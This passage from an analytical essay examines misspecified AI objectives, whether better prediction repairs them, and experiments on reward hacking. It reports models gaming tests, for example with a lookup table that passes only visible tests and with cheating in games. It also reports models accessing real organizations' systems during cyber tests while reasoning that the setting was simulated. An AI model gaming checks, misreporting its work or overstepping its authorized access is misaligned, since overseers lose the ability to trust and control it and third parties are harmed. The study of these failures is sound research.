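where *k* is how strongly the proxy reflects the truth. The gain can be tiny. Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. The even mixture is worth 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. With *k* at 0.1 and λ at 0.1, the agent's expected reward rises to about 0.5025. If the starting policies were all equally good, there would be nothing to gain.

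The proof's proxy is also more favorable than real ones because its errors aren't biased in any direction. A recommender that ignores well-being makes the same mistake about it every time. Even slight optimization pressure can make outcomes worse when an omitted harm is serious enough and closely tied to what the proxy rewards.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Falling short of the best possible result is not a catastrophe, and neither is breaking a vase. In November 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, proposed a scale that separates these cases. One end is *baseline value*, the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The other is *orthogonal value*, the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with what people want, which the paper defines as the future with the simplest possible description. Performance V is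 catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

A degree of 0 means that people do no better with the agent than without it, and a degree of 1 means that the agent has destroyed everything that makes the world better for them than an arbitrary world.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares. Reward is highest near one secret square and lowest near another. People have already moved close to the high-reward square and keep moving closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from their present position and 3.7 from the further progress they would make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to the two squares is as likely to be near one as the other. An agent that leaves people with a value of 7.0 is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.1,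 and one that leaves them with 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

The paper uses the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks, because losing a position on a grid would not matter to anyone. A program of 12 symbols can describe a world that fills a billion cells at random with 440 kinds of block. Such a world contains no parks or fine buildings, so a player who had spent years on a city would regard it as a disaster. It also almost certainly contains no buildings shaped like giant spiders, which a malicious agent might build for a player who is terrified of spiders. Orthogonal value is meant to capture this middle case, the harm done by an agent that is indifferent to people. The argument that every very simple description gives a world equally empty of such features is informal, and it depends on using an ordinary programming language.

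Because V is an average over everything that might happen, the scale doesn't distinguish between a certain loss and a chance of a larger one. An agent that is sure to destroy a tenth of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value has the same degree of catastrophe as one with a 10% chance of destroying all of it. People who care especially about irreversible losses would want to tell these apart.

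The three researchers had first used a different definition in an early version of the March paper. It set the catastrophic level at whatever a maximally competent agent would achieve while pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They abandoned it because it depended on what such an agent is likely to do in the environment, which isn't obvious. The new definition doesn't assume that a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal would be catastrophic, so anyone who claims this has to prove it for the environment in question.

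## Whether knowing more about people also repairs the objective

Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that a designer writes the objective before the agent learns anything about its environment. But the environment includes people, and a system that predicts the world well should also predict what they want. It seems odd to expect a robot to break a vase it knows its owner loves. This is the most serious objection to Premise 3, the claim that better prediction does not repair the objective.

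### The case against the "dumb superintelligence"

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by eliminating humanity. Melanie Mitchell (2019), also a computer scientist, replied in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* that such a machine is implausible because it would be far smarter than any person yet lack ordinary common sense. She expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its objectives as people do, along with the rest of its intelligence and through life in human society. Common sense, values and social judgement would then temper how it pursued those objectives, because she thinks general intelligence requires all three. She admits that she can't prove this.

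In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker described scenarios in which an AI is brilliant enough to rewire human brains but foolish enough to misunderstand a simple request as "self-refuting", because interpreting what a speaker intends is itself part of intelligence. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, gave an everyday example in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). When he asks his self-driving Tesla to take him to the grocery store, it takes him to the Safeway where he usually shops.

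Pinker and Kaplan show at most that a capable system will understand what people mean. Mitchell claims that it will also come to share their values, and only her claim challenges Premise 3. Pinker himself denies that understanding leads to caring. He writes elsewhere in the essay that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and argues from this that a clever machine would have no urge to dominate people. By the same reasoning, it would have no urge to respect their wishes unless somebody gave it one.

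The evidence for Mitchell's claim comes mainly from humans. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), she argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that intelligence could exist apart from goals and values. But the people psychologists study all share an evolutionary history and grew up among other people. Even among people, someone can understand others without caring about them, as a skilled con artist does.

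According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell also argued that a machine that misses the meaning of incomplete instructions would not deserve to be called truly intelligent. She may be right about the word, but a system could be dangerous without being intelligent in that sense. In her later essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she observes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argues that language models still don't understand language as people do. If she is right, AI systems can be highly competent without humanlike understanding, which makes this danger more realistic.

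### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The usual reply grew out of an argument with Richard Loosemore, who held that a machine unable to distinguish "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to be dangerous. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that "the genie knows, but doesn't care." A superintelligent system could work out exactly what its programmers wanted, and even that they would regret how they had programmed it. That knowledge would be in its world model, but it would change the system's plans only if the objective gave weight to what the programmers wanted.

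*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* applies this to the drip. The AI listens to the people who protest, understands them and revises its beliefs. It still carries on, because its objective doesn't refer to what its programmers meant. In the same way, people who know that natural selection favoured sex because it produces children still use contraception.

Bensinger thought that making "do what we mean" the objective would help if anyone could do it. But he expected that programmers would have to build the instruction into an early version of the system, which would not yet be clever enough to interpret it. By the time the system could understand what they meant, it would already have some other objective and no reason to replace it.

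### Barnett's answer

Language models did not follow this order. They learned to interpret everyday English and give sensible answers to moral questions long before anyone had built a superintelligence. People on MIRI's side conceded that they had not expected this so early.

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI should be more optimistic because GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an ordinary person. He accepted that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. But giving a system a good objective first requires a function that rates how good any outcome is, and this had looked very hard to write because human values are so complicated.

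It also gave its judgements in plain text. A system that understands human values could still lie about them or stay silent. If it states them on request, developers can use its answers to write the objective of the next system, even if its knowledge of people never changes its own objective. Developers already do something like this with reward models, which often start out as pretrained language models. Whatever the pretrained model has learned about people is then available when it scores another model's answers.

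Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into a system's predictions was always the easier task, and getting them into its preferences the hard one. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubted that GPT-4 had shown the relevant skill. Knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is an ordinary human judgement, but an objective for a very capable system has to remain right when the system searches for whatever scores best, including outcomes nobody has considered.

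One participant compared Barnett's idea to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model built into the system would share the system's knowledge of the situation. Soares worried that an objective that refers to an AI's model of people, rather than to the people themselves, could lead to very different outcomes if the model has subtle flaws.

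Barnett asked for a prediction of something people could do that models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect the model to come up with the idea of having the machine work out what people would want. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the disagreement, so the two sides never agreed on a test.

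Barnett is right that better prediction gives developers better information for specifying an objective. But GPT-4's answers to everyday dilemmas are evidence only about cases people can check. The recommender's proxy also looked reliable until the system pushed diversity and well-being below the levels its designers had seen.

### Where the objective refers to people

How much better prediction helps depends on how a system's objective uses what it knows about people. Let *w* stand for what the owner wants. The score of a plan *a* is then

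score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × P(w) × U(o, w), summed over all outcomes o and all possibilities for w.

P(w), the system's estimate of what the owner wants, is part of its world model. Learning about people improves P(w), but it affects the plan in this way only if the objective U depends on *w*.

Robot B's objective is fixed before learning and counts only time, so U is the same whatever the owner wants. Even if the robot becomes certain that its owner treasures the vase, the direct route still scores 1.

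Knowing the owner better may even make things worse. Suppose the owner is in the room half the time and, when there, stops the robot if it takes the direct route, which lowers the robot's score by 3 units. A robot that can't tell when the owner will be there scores the direct route at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −0.5, so it always goes round. Once it learns the owner's schedule, it takes the direct route whenever the owner is out, and expected breakage rises from 0 to 2 per crossing.

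Adding a penalty for complaints doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that brings about whatever future its user specifies, but avoids any future in which the user presses a regret button. In one possible future, a burning beam falls and kills the user as they reach for the button. The device scores that future very highly because the button is never pressed.

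**An objective defined as what people want.** Now suppose the robot's objective is whatever the owner wants, so U does depend on *w*. The owner either values the vase at 10 units or doesn't care about it, and *p* is the robot's probability that they value it. The direct route scores 1 − 0.4 × 10 × *p* = 1 − 4*p*, so the robot takes it only while *p* is below 0.25. At *p* = 0.1, the score is 0.6 and the robot takes the direct route. If it then sees the owner dust the vase every day and insure it, *p* might rise to 0.9. The score would fall to −2.6 and the robot would go round, although its objective hasn't changed.

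Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, reported on the hope of teaching machines people's true desires instead of having them follow commands. One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers people's goals by watching what they do. Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine, notes that researchers have used it to train machines to play video games, but she doubts that it will extend to ideas like kindness, which she considers much more complex and dependent on context than anything machines have learned this way so far. She also mentions obstacles that other writers have noted to teaching machines human values by any method, such as people's habit of acting against their own values.

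Behaviour is evidence of what people want only under some assumption about how they choose. Suppose the owner treasures the vase but, like Robot A, badly underestimates the chance of breaking it and so takes the direct route. The robot assumes its owner knows the risk, so it expects an owner who treasured the vase to take that route 10% of the time and one who didn't to take it 90% of the time. If *p* starts at 0.5, the direct route scores −1 and the robot goes round. After it sees the owner take the direct route once, *p* falls to 0.1 and the robot starts taking that route itself. After a second time, *p* is about 0.01.

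More observation has made this robot more certain of the wrong answer. A robot that allowed for its owner making mistakes could correct itself, for instance by noticing how upset the owner was when the vase broke. But if its designers had ruled out such mistakes, no amount of evidence would help. In practice, the rule that links behaviour to wants is part of the objective, because it determines what counts as wanting something.

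Designers might also score the robot on the owner's approval instead of the owner's wants, since approval is much easier to observe. Suppose the robot can glue a broken vase together and turn the crack to the wall, which takes 0.5 units of time. It then loses the 10 units only if the owner notices, with probability *q*, so the direct route scores 1 − 0.4 × (0.5 + 10q) = 0.8 − 4q. A robot that expects the owner always to notice scores the route at −3.2 and goes round. A robot that can predict the owner's habits well enough to get *q* below 0.2 takes the direct route, so better prediction increases the harm in this case.

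A system may not learn from approval ratings that its designers cared about anything else. Soares recalled Yudkowsky's argument about an AI that is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they rate highly. The AI could test this by making something that only looks good. People would rate it highly, and the AI would conclude that ratings were the goal.

A system could also predict people's answers instead of asking them. Yudkowsky (2015) discussed the claim that such a system fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if a system that actually asked would also fail. He thought this seemed true as long as nothing went wrong. But someone may answer the hundredth question differently if they haven't seen the 99 that the system answered for them. The system might also choose what it shows people to get a particular answer.

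Most of today's AI assistants are trained to follow instructions as people mean them. A well-trained robot asked to cross a room quickly would infer that it should also avoid breaking anything. A better model of people helps it make such inferences, but whether it acts on them depends on its training.

In *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn what people consider good from human text, and that they follow their developers' intentions better as they become more capable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), he said that models now understand human values "fairly innately". John Wentworth's earlier *Alignment By Default* examined a similar possibility and put the chance of getting aligned AI that way at about 10%.

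Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment in which a simulated trading agent used inside information while its managers pressed it for results. When the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged this, the agent almost never did it. He concludes that it had been trying to please its managers and had misjudged what they wanted. If so, the illegal trades came from ignorance, and better prediction would reduce them.

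A commenter on the essay cited a result that is harder to explain this way. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks. The prompt included instructions to report such tasks and not to write answers that merely passed the tests, so the model did not have to guess what the user wanted. Another commenter suggested that models behave differently in conversation and in coding because of how developers train them. That would fit both results, since training on coding tasks often rewards passing the tests.

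It isn't always clear which kind of failure has occurred. A third commenter asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it apparently couldn't read, and it invented some that looked right. If the model failed to detect that it couldn't read the document, better prediction should help, but if training had rewarded answers that look right to users, better prediction would make the inventions more convincing. The commenters disagreed about which had happened, and the conversation alone isn't enough to tell.

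*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as an incomplete version of what the user intends. It leaves out some requirements, constraints the user took for granted and alternatives they rejected without saying so. A system that treats the prompt as evidence of the user's intention can fill these gaps, and does so better as it learns more about people. A system that tries only to satisfy the prompt's wording is in Robot B's position. Training may not favour the first system over the second where the people or tests scoring them can't tell the difference.

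*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models directly on a visible reward in simple grid worlds and measured safety separately. The reward rose, but safety did not improve and sometimes got worse. Learning from human text beforehand did not prevent this.

Kaplan's example also counts against him. When an OpenAI model broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, he took it as proof that AI systems have no goals of their own, because the model then finished its task and reported its results. But he also writes that the model used flaws in both companies' systems to "cheat the evaluation". The model harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, even though it was only doing its assigned task.

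Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer in early 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Training on people's approval becomes riskier as the models' work gets harder for people to check. One participant in the Barnett exchange accepted that current models care about people's preferences but doubted whether they still would under much greater optimization pressure.

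### When Premise 3 holds

Premise 3 holds for a system if nothing it learns about people's wishes can change how it ranks outcomes, and if nobody uses what it has learned to correct its objective. Robot B meets the first condition, but the second could fail if its owner asked a better-informed system what the robot's objective should include.

If a system's objective refers to people's wishes, Premise 3 applies only to the rule that defines what counts as a wish. If that rule is sound, better prediction can help the system work out what people want, including that they value a vase no designer mentioned. But if the rule counts whatever the owner approves of, better prediction helps the robot keep that approval by hiding a crack in the vase.

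Designers may therefore have to specify much less than Marklund and colleagues' bound of 2.3 million bits suggests. One participant in the Barnett exchange argued that what matters is how complicated an objective is for a system that already has a good world model. "What the owner wants" could then be a fairly short rule, because the world model contains the details. But "what the owner will approve of" and "what the test will accept" are short too. A better world model makes all three easier to specify, but training still has to pick out the right one.

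## Do more capable systems exploit flawed objectives more? The experiments

Premise 2, the claim that better prediction increases omitted harm, is easiest to test with reward hacking, because researchers can write a proxy, separately measure what they really want, and check whether the two diverge. But few experiments vary prediction alone. Most compare larger models with smaller ones, or longer training with shorter, which changes both how well a system predicts and how hard it searches.

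The experiments only partly support many researchers' expectation that more capable systems exploit flawed objectives more. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) assume this in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, where they propose a hypothesis to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter".

### A car that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine proxy rewards, each wrong in a known way. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting. They also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

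In one traffic simulation, an agent controls one of the cars trying to join a busy highway from a ramp. The true objective is a short average journey, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp.

Stopping scores well because it raises the average speed, even when it makes the average journey longer. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stays put, 20 cars travel at 30 and one at 0, so the average is 28.6. Over 3 kilometres, everyone's journey takes 111 seconds if the car merges. If it stops, 20 drivers take 100 seconds, but if the last one waits an hour, the average journey is 267 seconds.

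Beyond a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Larger networks earned less true reward on five of the nine proxies, and on four of those the drop was sudden. Tests on only the smaller networks would have given little warning. This resembles Bostrom's pivot because the proxy always favoured stopping the car, but only the larger networks learned to do it.

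The pandemic experiment comes closest to varying prediction alone. The agent sets the level of social distancing, and its proxy counts infections and the severity of restrictions but ignores their political cost. Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about infections. Its proxy reward stayed about the same, and its true reward fell, as Premise 2 implies, but only slightly.

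Results in Riverraid were mixed. In one version, the proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents earned a high proxy reward through a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start. In another version, the proxy put too little weight on flying smoothly. Larger networks did not lower the true reward there, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

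In most settings, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across runs of the same policy, even where optimizing the proxy did damage. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much their behavior differed from that of a smaller network that people had checked. On at least one of five tasks, each detector did worse than guessing or only slightly better.

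### Past the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Checking a reward model's scores against human judgements is expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

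They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Under both methods, the true score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d),

where R is the gain in true score and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α is how fast the true score improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was R = d × (α − β × log d), which also rises and then falls.

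With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when it chooses among about 1,400 answers, and falls to 1.16 when it chooses among 60,000. The researchers found their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted their results for up to 60,000.

Normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal failures, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

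Larger reward models and more labelled data both improved true scores. This modestly supports Barnett's argument that developers can use a better model of people to write a better objective.

The size of the language model mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy initially gave better answers and gained less from optimization, but both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the proxy score and the true score was also almost the same. So the harm depended on how far training had moved the policy rather than on its initial capability.

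This result may differ from the traffic experiment's because the two studies varied different things. Pan and colleagues trained networks from scratch, and only the larger ones learned to exploit the proxy. Gao and colleagues used two policies that could already write fluent text, so there may have been few exploits that only the larger one could use. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could.

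They also tried penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy during reinforcement learning. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score at any given divergence, although the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

### Stronger models with a smaller gap

In experiments on language models from 2026, more capable models often do less reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an entire operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. A second, hidden set of tests used the same features in combination, as a real user would. The paper measures reward hacking as the share of visible tests the program passes minus the share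 of hidden tests it passes.

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Stronger models did much better on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore shrank as capability rose, but it remained even for the strongest models. With Claude Code as the agent, it was between 43 and 48 percentage points.

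In one run, an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. During its search, it wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it selected the table.

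Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built each feature separately and never made the features work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records couldn't read columns from joined tables. The agent may have been unable to build a working database, or it may have done no more than the visible tests required. Only the second would be reward hacking in the sense of Premise 2. SpecBench's gap includes both kinds of failure, so some of the gap's decline probably reflects better programming rather than greater reluctance to exploit tests.

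Letting the agents search longer did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the task fixed and varied the size of the model and the quality of its objective. They trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, which read images and text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A better reward also compared the answer with a reference answer. A much larger model then judged whether each response was an exploit, and whether it was better or worse than the smaller model's response from before reinforcement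 learning.

| | 2 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate, poor reward | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Change in quality, poor reward | −0.98 | −0.64 |
| Exploit rate, better reward | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Change in quality, better reward | +0.21 | +0.22 |

The quality scores are on a 10-point scale. The largest model exploited the poor reward less than half as often as the smallest, but training still made it worse, lowering the quality of its answers in 54.9% of cases. The better reward improved the average answer at all four sizes. In this experiment, correcting the objective mattered more than making the model sixteen times larger.

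Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. With one training algorithm, the exploit rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as the models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters. With another, the rate stayed at 67% to 68%, and performance on harmless questions dropped more in the larger models.

More information in the reward didn't always help either. A third reward added a check that used keyword matching to see whether the answer mentioned details from the image. At the smallest size, the exploit rate was slightly higher with the check (27.7%) than without it (25.5%). In a separate experiment on charts, a capable model judged whether the answer used the image, and this check reduced hacking.

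### Similar ability, different training

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that equally capable models hack at different rates, so capability alone does not explain reward hacking. The benchmark gives an agent files, a command line and a task such as analysing logs or speeding up a program. Each task has an honest solution and some shortcuts, such as a leftover file that contains the answers. The instructions do not mention cheating. Hidden checks score the result, and separate rules check the agent's actions for exploits, so a run can be both correct and exploitative.

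Thaman tested 13 models, the newest from late 2025. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
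| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost the same share of tasks, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between solving tasks and exploiting them is only about 0.26.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the most useful pair to compare, because they share an architecture and learned from the same text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on the base model. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times higher than V3's, and it was higher in all four types of task. Among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those whose training relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also produced more exploits.

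This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also didn't get the training on good examples that V3 received, which may partly explain its higher rate. The exploits on the list also don't all seem equally bad. In one case, o3 found a file of precomputed answers in its working folder and copied them, which took two steps where an honest solution took about eight. Nobody had told it not to use the file, and a person might have done the same and thought it sensible.

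Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided some of this ambiguity by planting the exploits themselves. Language models played text games such as Wordle and Battleship with access to a simulated file system containing hidden solutions, a bug in the game's code or the opponent's private instructions. The software recorded any use of these. The researchers counted how often each model cheated at least once in a series of three games, and how often it won when it didn't cheat.

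GPT-5.4 cheated least, in 8.5% of series on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast most, in 28.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often without cheating (58.3%) and cheated in 9.5% of series. Gemma 4, the weakest player, won 39.6% of its honest games and cheated in 9.0% of series. The correlation between winning honestly and cheating is about 0.33 across the 12 models but falls to about 0.08 without Gemma 4. There is therefore almost no sign that stronger players cheat more. Cheating rates also varied by type of exploit. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of series.

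### Shortcuts return on harder tasks

Every result so far compares models on a fixed set of tasks, but Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two puzzles harder by adding disks or extra shuffles. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty in most of the five models they tested. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all the models but didn't eliminate it. When models played 10 games in a row, they often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

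Thaman's harder versions kept the same shortcuts but made the tasks take more work to solve legitimately, through larger files, tighter limits and misleading extra data. All 13 models exploited the shortcuts more often. For a model that had no exploits on the original versions, the increase was too small to be conclusive, but the agreement across models is hard to attribute to chance. Exploits also became much more common when an agent had to complete five linked steps instead of four. The fifth step is the first that is checked against hidden data, so the agent can't confirm that it has succeeded.

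SpecBench shows the same tendency for longer programs. Among tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between scores on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, because some long programs divide easily into independent parts.

A simple rule reproduces much of this pattern. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut whenever the honest solution needs more steps than the shortcut plus a margin that represents its reluctance to cheat. In Thaman's tasks, a successful honest solution typically took 12 steps in the standard version and 23 in the harder one. If the shortcut takes 2 steps and the margin is 15, the agent is honest on the standard task, since 12 is less than 17, and cheats on the harder one. An agent twice as efficient would need only 11.5 steps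 for the harder task and would do it honestly. On a task twice as hard as that one, it would need 23 steps and would cheat.

Training can change the margin. With a margin of 5 instead of 15, the first agent would also cheat on the standard task, which is one way to describe the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. Greater capability makes honest solutions easier, but it also helps an agent find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, as the larger networks did in the traffic simulation.

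On this account, stronger models hack less on fixed tasks partly because they have less need to. But people usually give more capable agents longer and harder work. If difficulty grows as fast as ability, the exploit rate may not fall. No experiment here tracks the tasks people actually assign over time, so the net effect remains uncertain.

### How much of the improvement is real

Developers have also trained newer models against the kinds of hacking they can see. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9% on Thaman's standard tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had rates of zero. But Opus 4.5 often cheated on the impossible coding tasks that Anthropic gave it, where cheating is the only way to pass.

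Thaman's rules can also miss exploits because they detect only six known types, so the measured rates are lower bounds. More capable models may find exploits of other types, and a falling measured rate would then be partly an artefact of the test. But this can't explain why o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are about equally able on these tasks, differ so much on the same rules, unless Opus 4.5 is much better at hiding exploits. In models that displayed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually one that presented the shortcut as an efficient way to work. A monitor that reads reasoning could miss the other 28%.

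Training is therefore the most persuasive explanation for the differences between models. Reinforcement learning on a flawed signal seems to teach models to exploit it, and later training can suppress this behaviour. But Pan and colleagues' results show that more capability can make the effects of the same flaw much worse, and Yao and colleagues' largest model was still worse after training on a poor reward than before it. Capability seems dangerous mainly when training pushes a system towards a bad proxy and does nothing to discourage exploiting it.

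Changing the tasks can also reduce exploits without changing the model. Thaman removed the leftover answer files, protected the scoring code and checked each step, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models find subtler exploits, unless the tests improve too.

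### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

The benchmarks measure exploits in settings that researchers built for the purpose. In 2026, several of Anthropic's models caused harm outside such settings, and understanding why depends partly on what they believed at the time. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

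In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The four incidents took place in seven runs and involved four models. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The models worked alone, kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they did.

Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation and the company believed them. The September assessment withdrew that account and said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It instead found biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*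 (2026), published in August, had already used the similar term "motivated reasoning".

Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic gave separate copies of the model individual pieces of that evidence without the rest of the transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system, so the model was capable of interpreting the evidence correctly. Researchers then reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

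The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped at once when it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on, so Anthropic thinks the stop may have been luck. This variation between runs resembles the erratic errors described in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Adding clues that nobody had authorized the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue.

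Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and thinks this may explain some of the improvement.

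Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better but disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it was awareness of being tested, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

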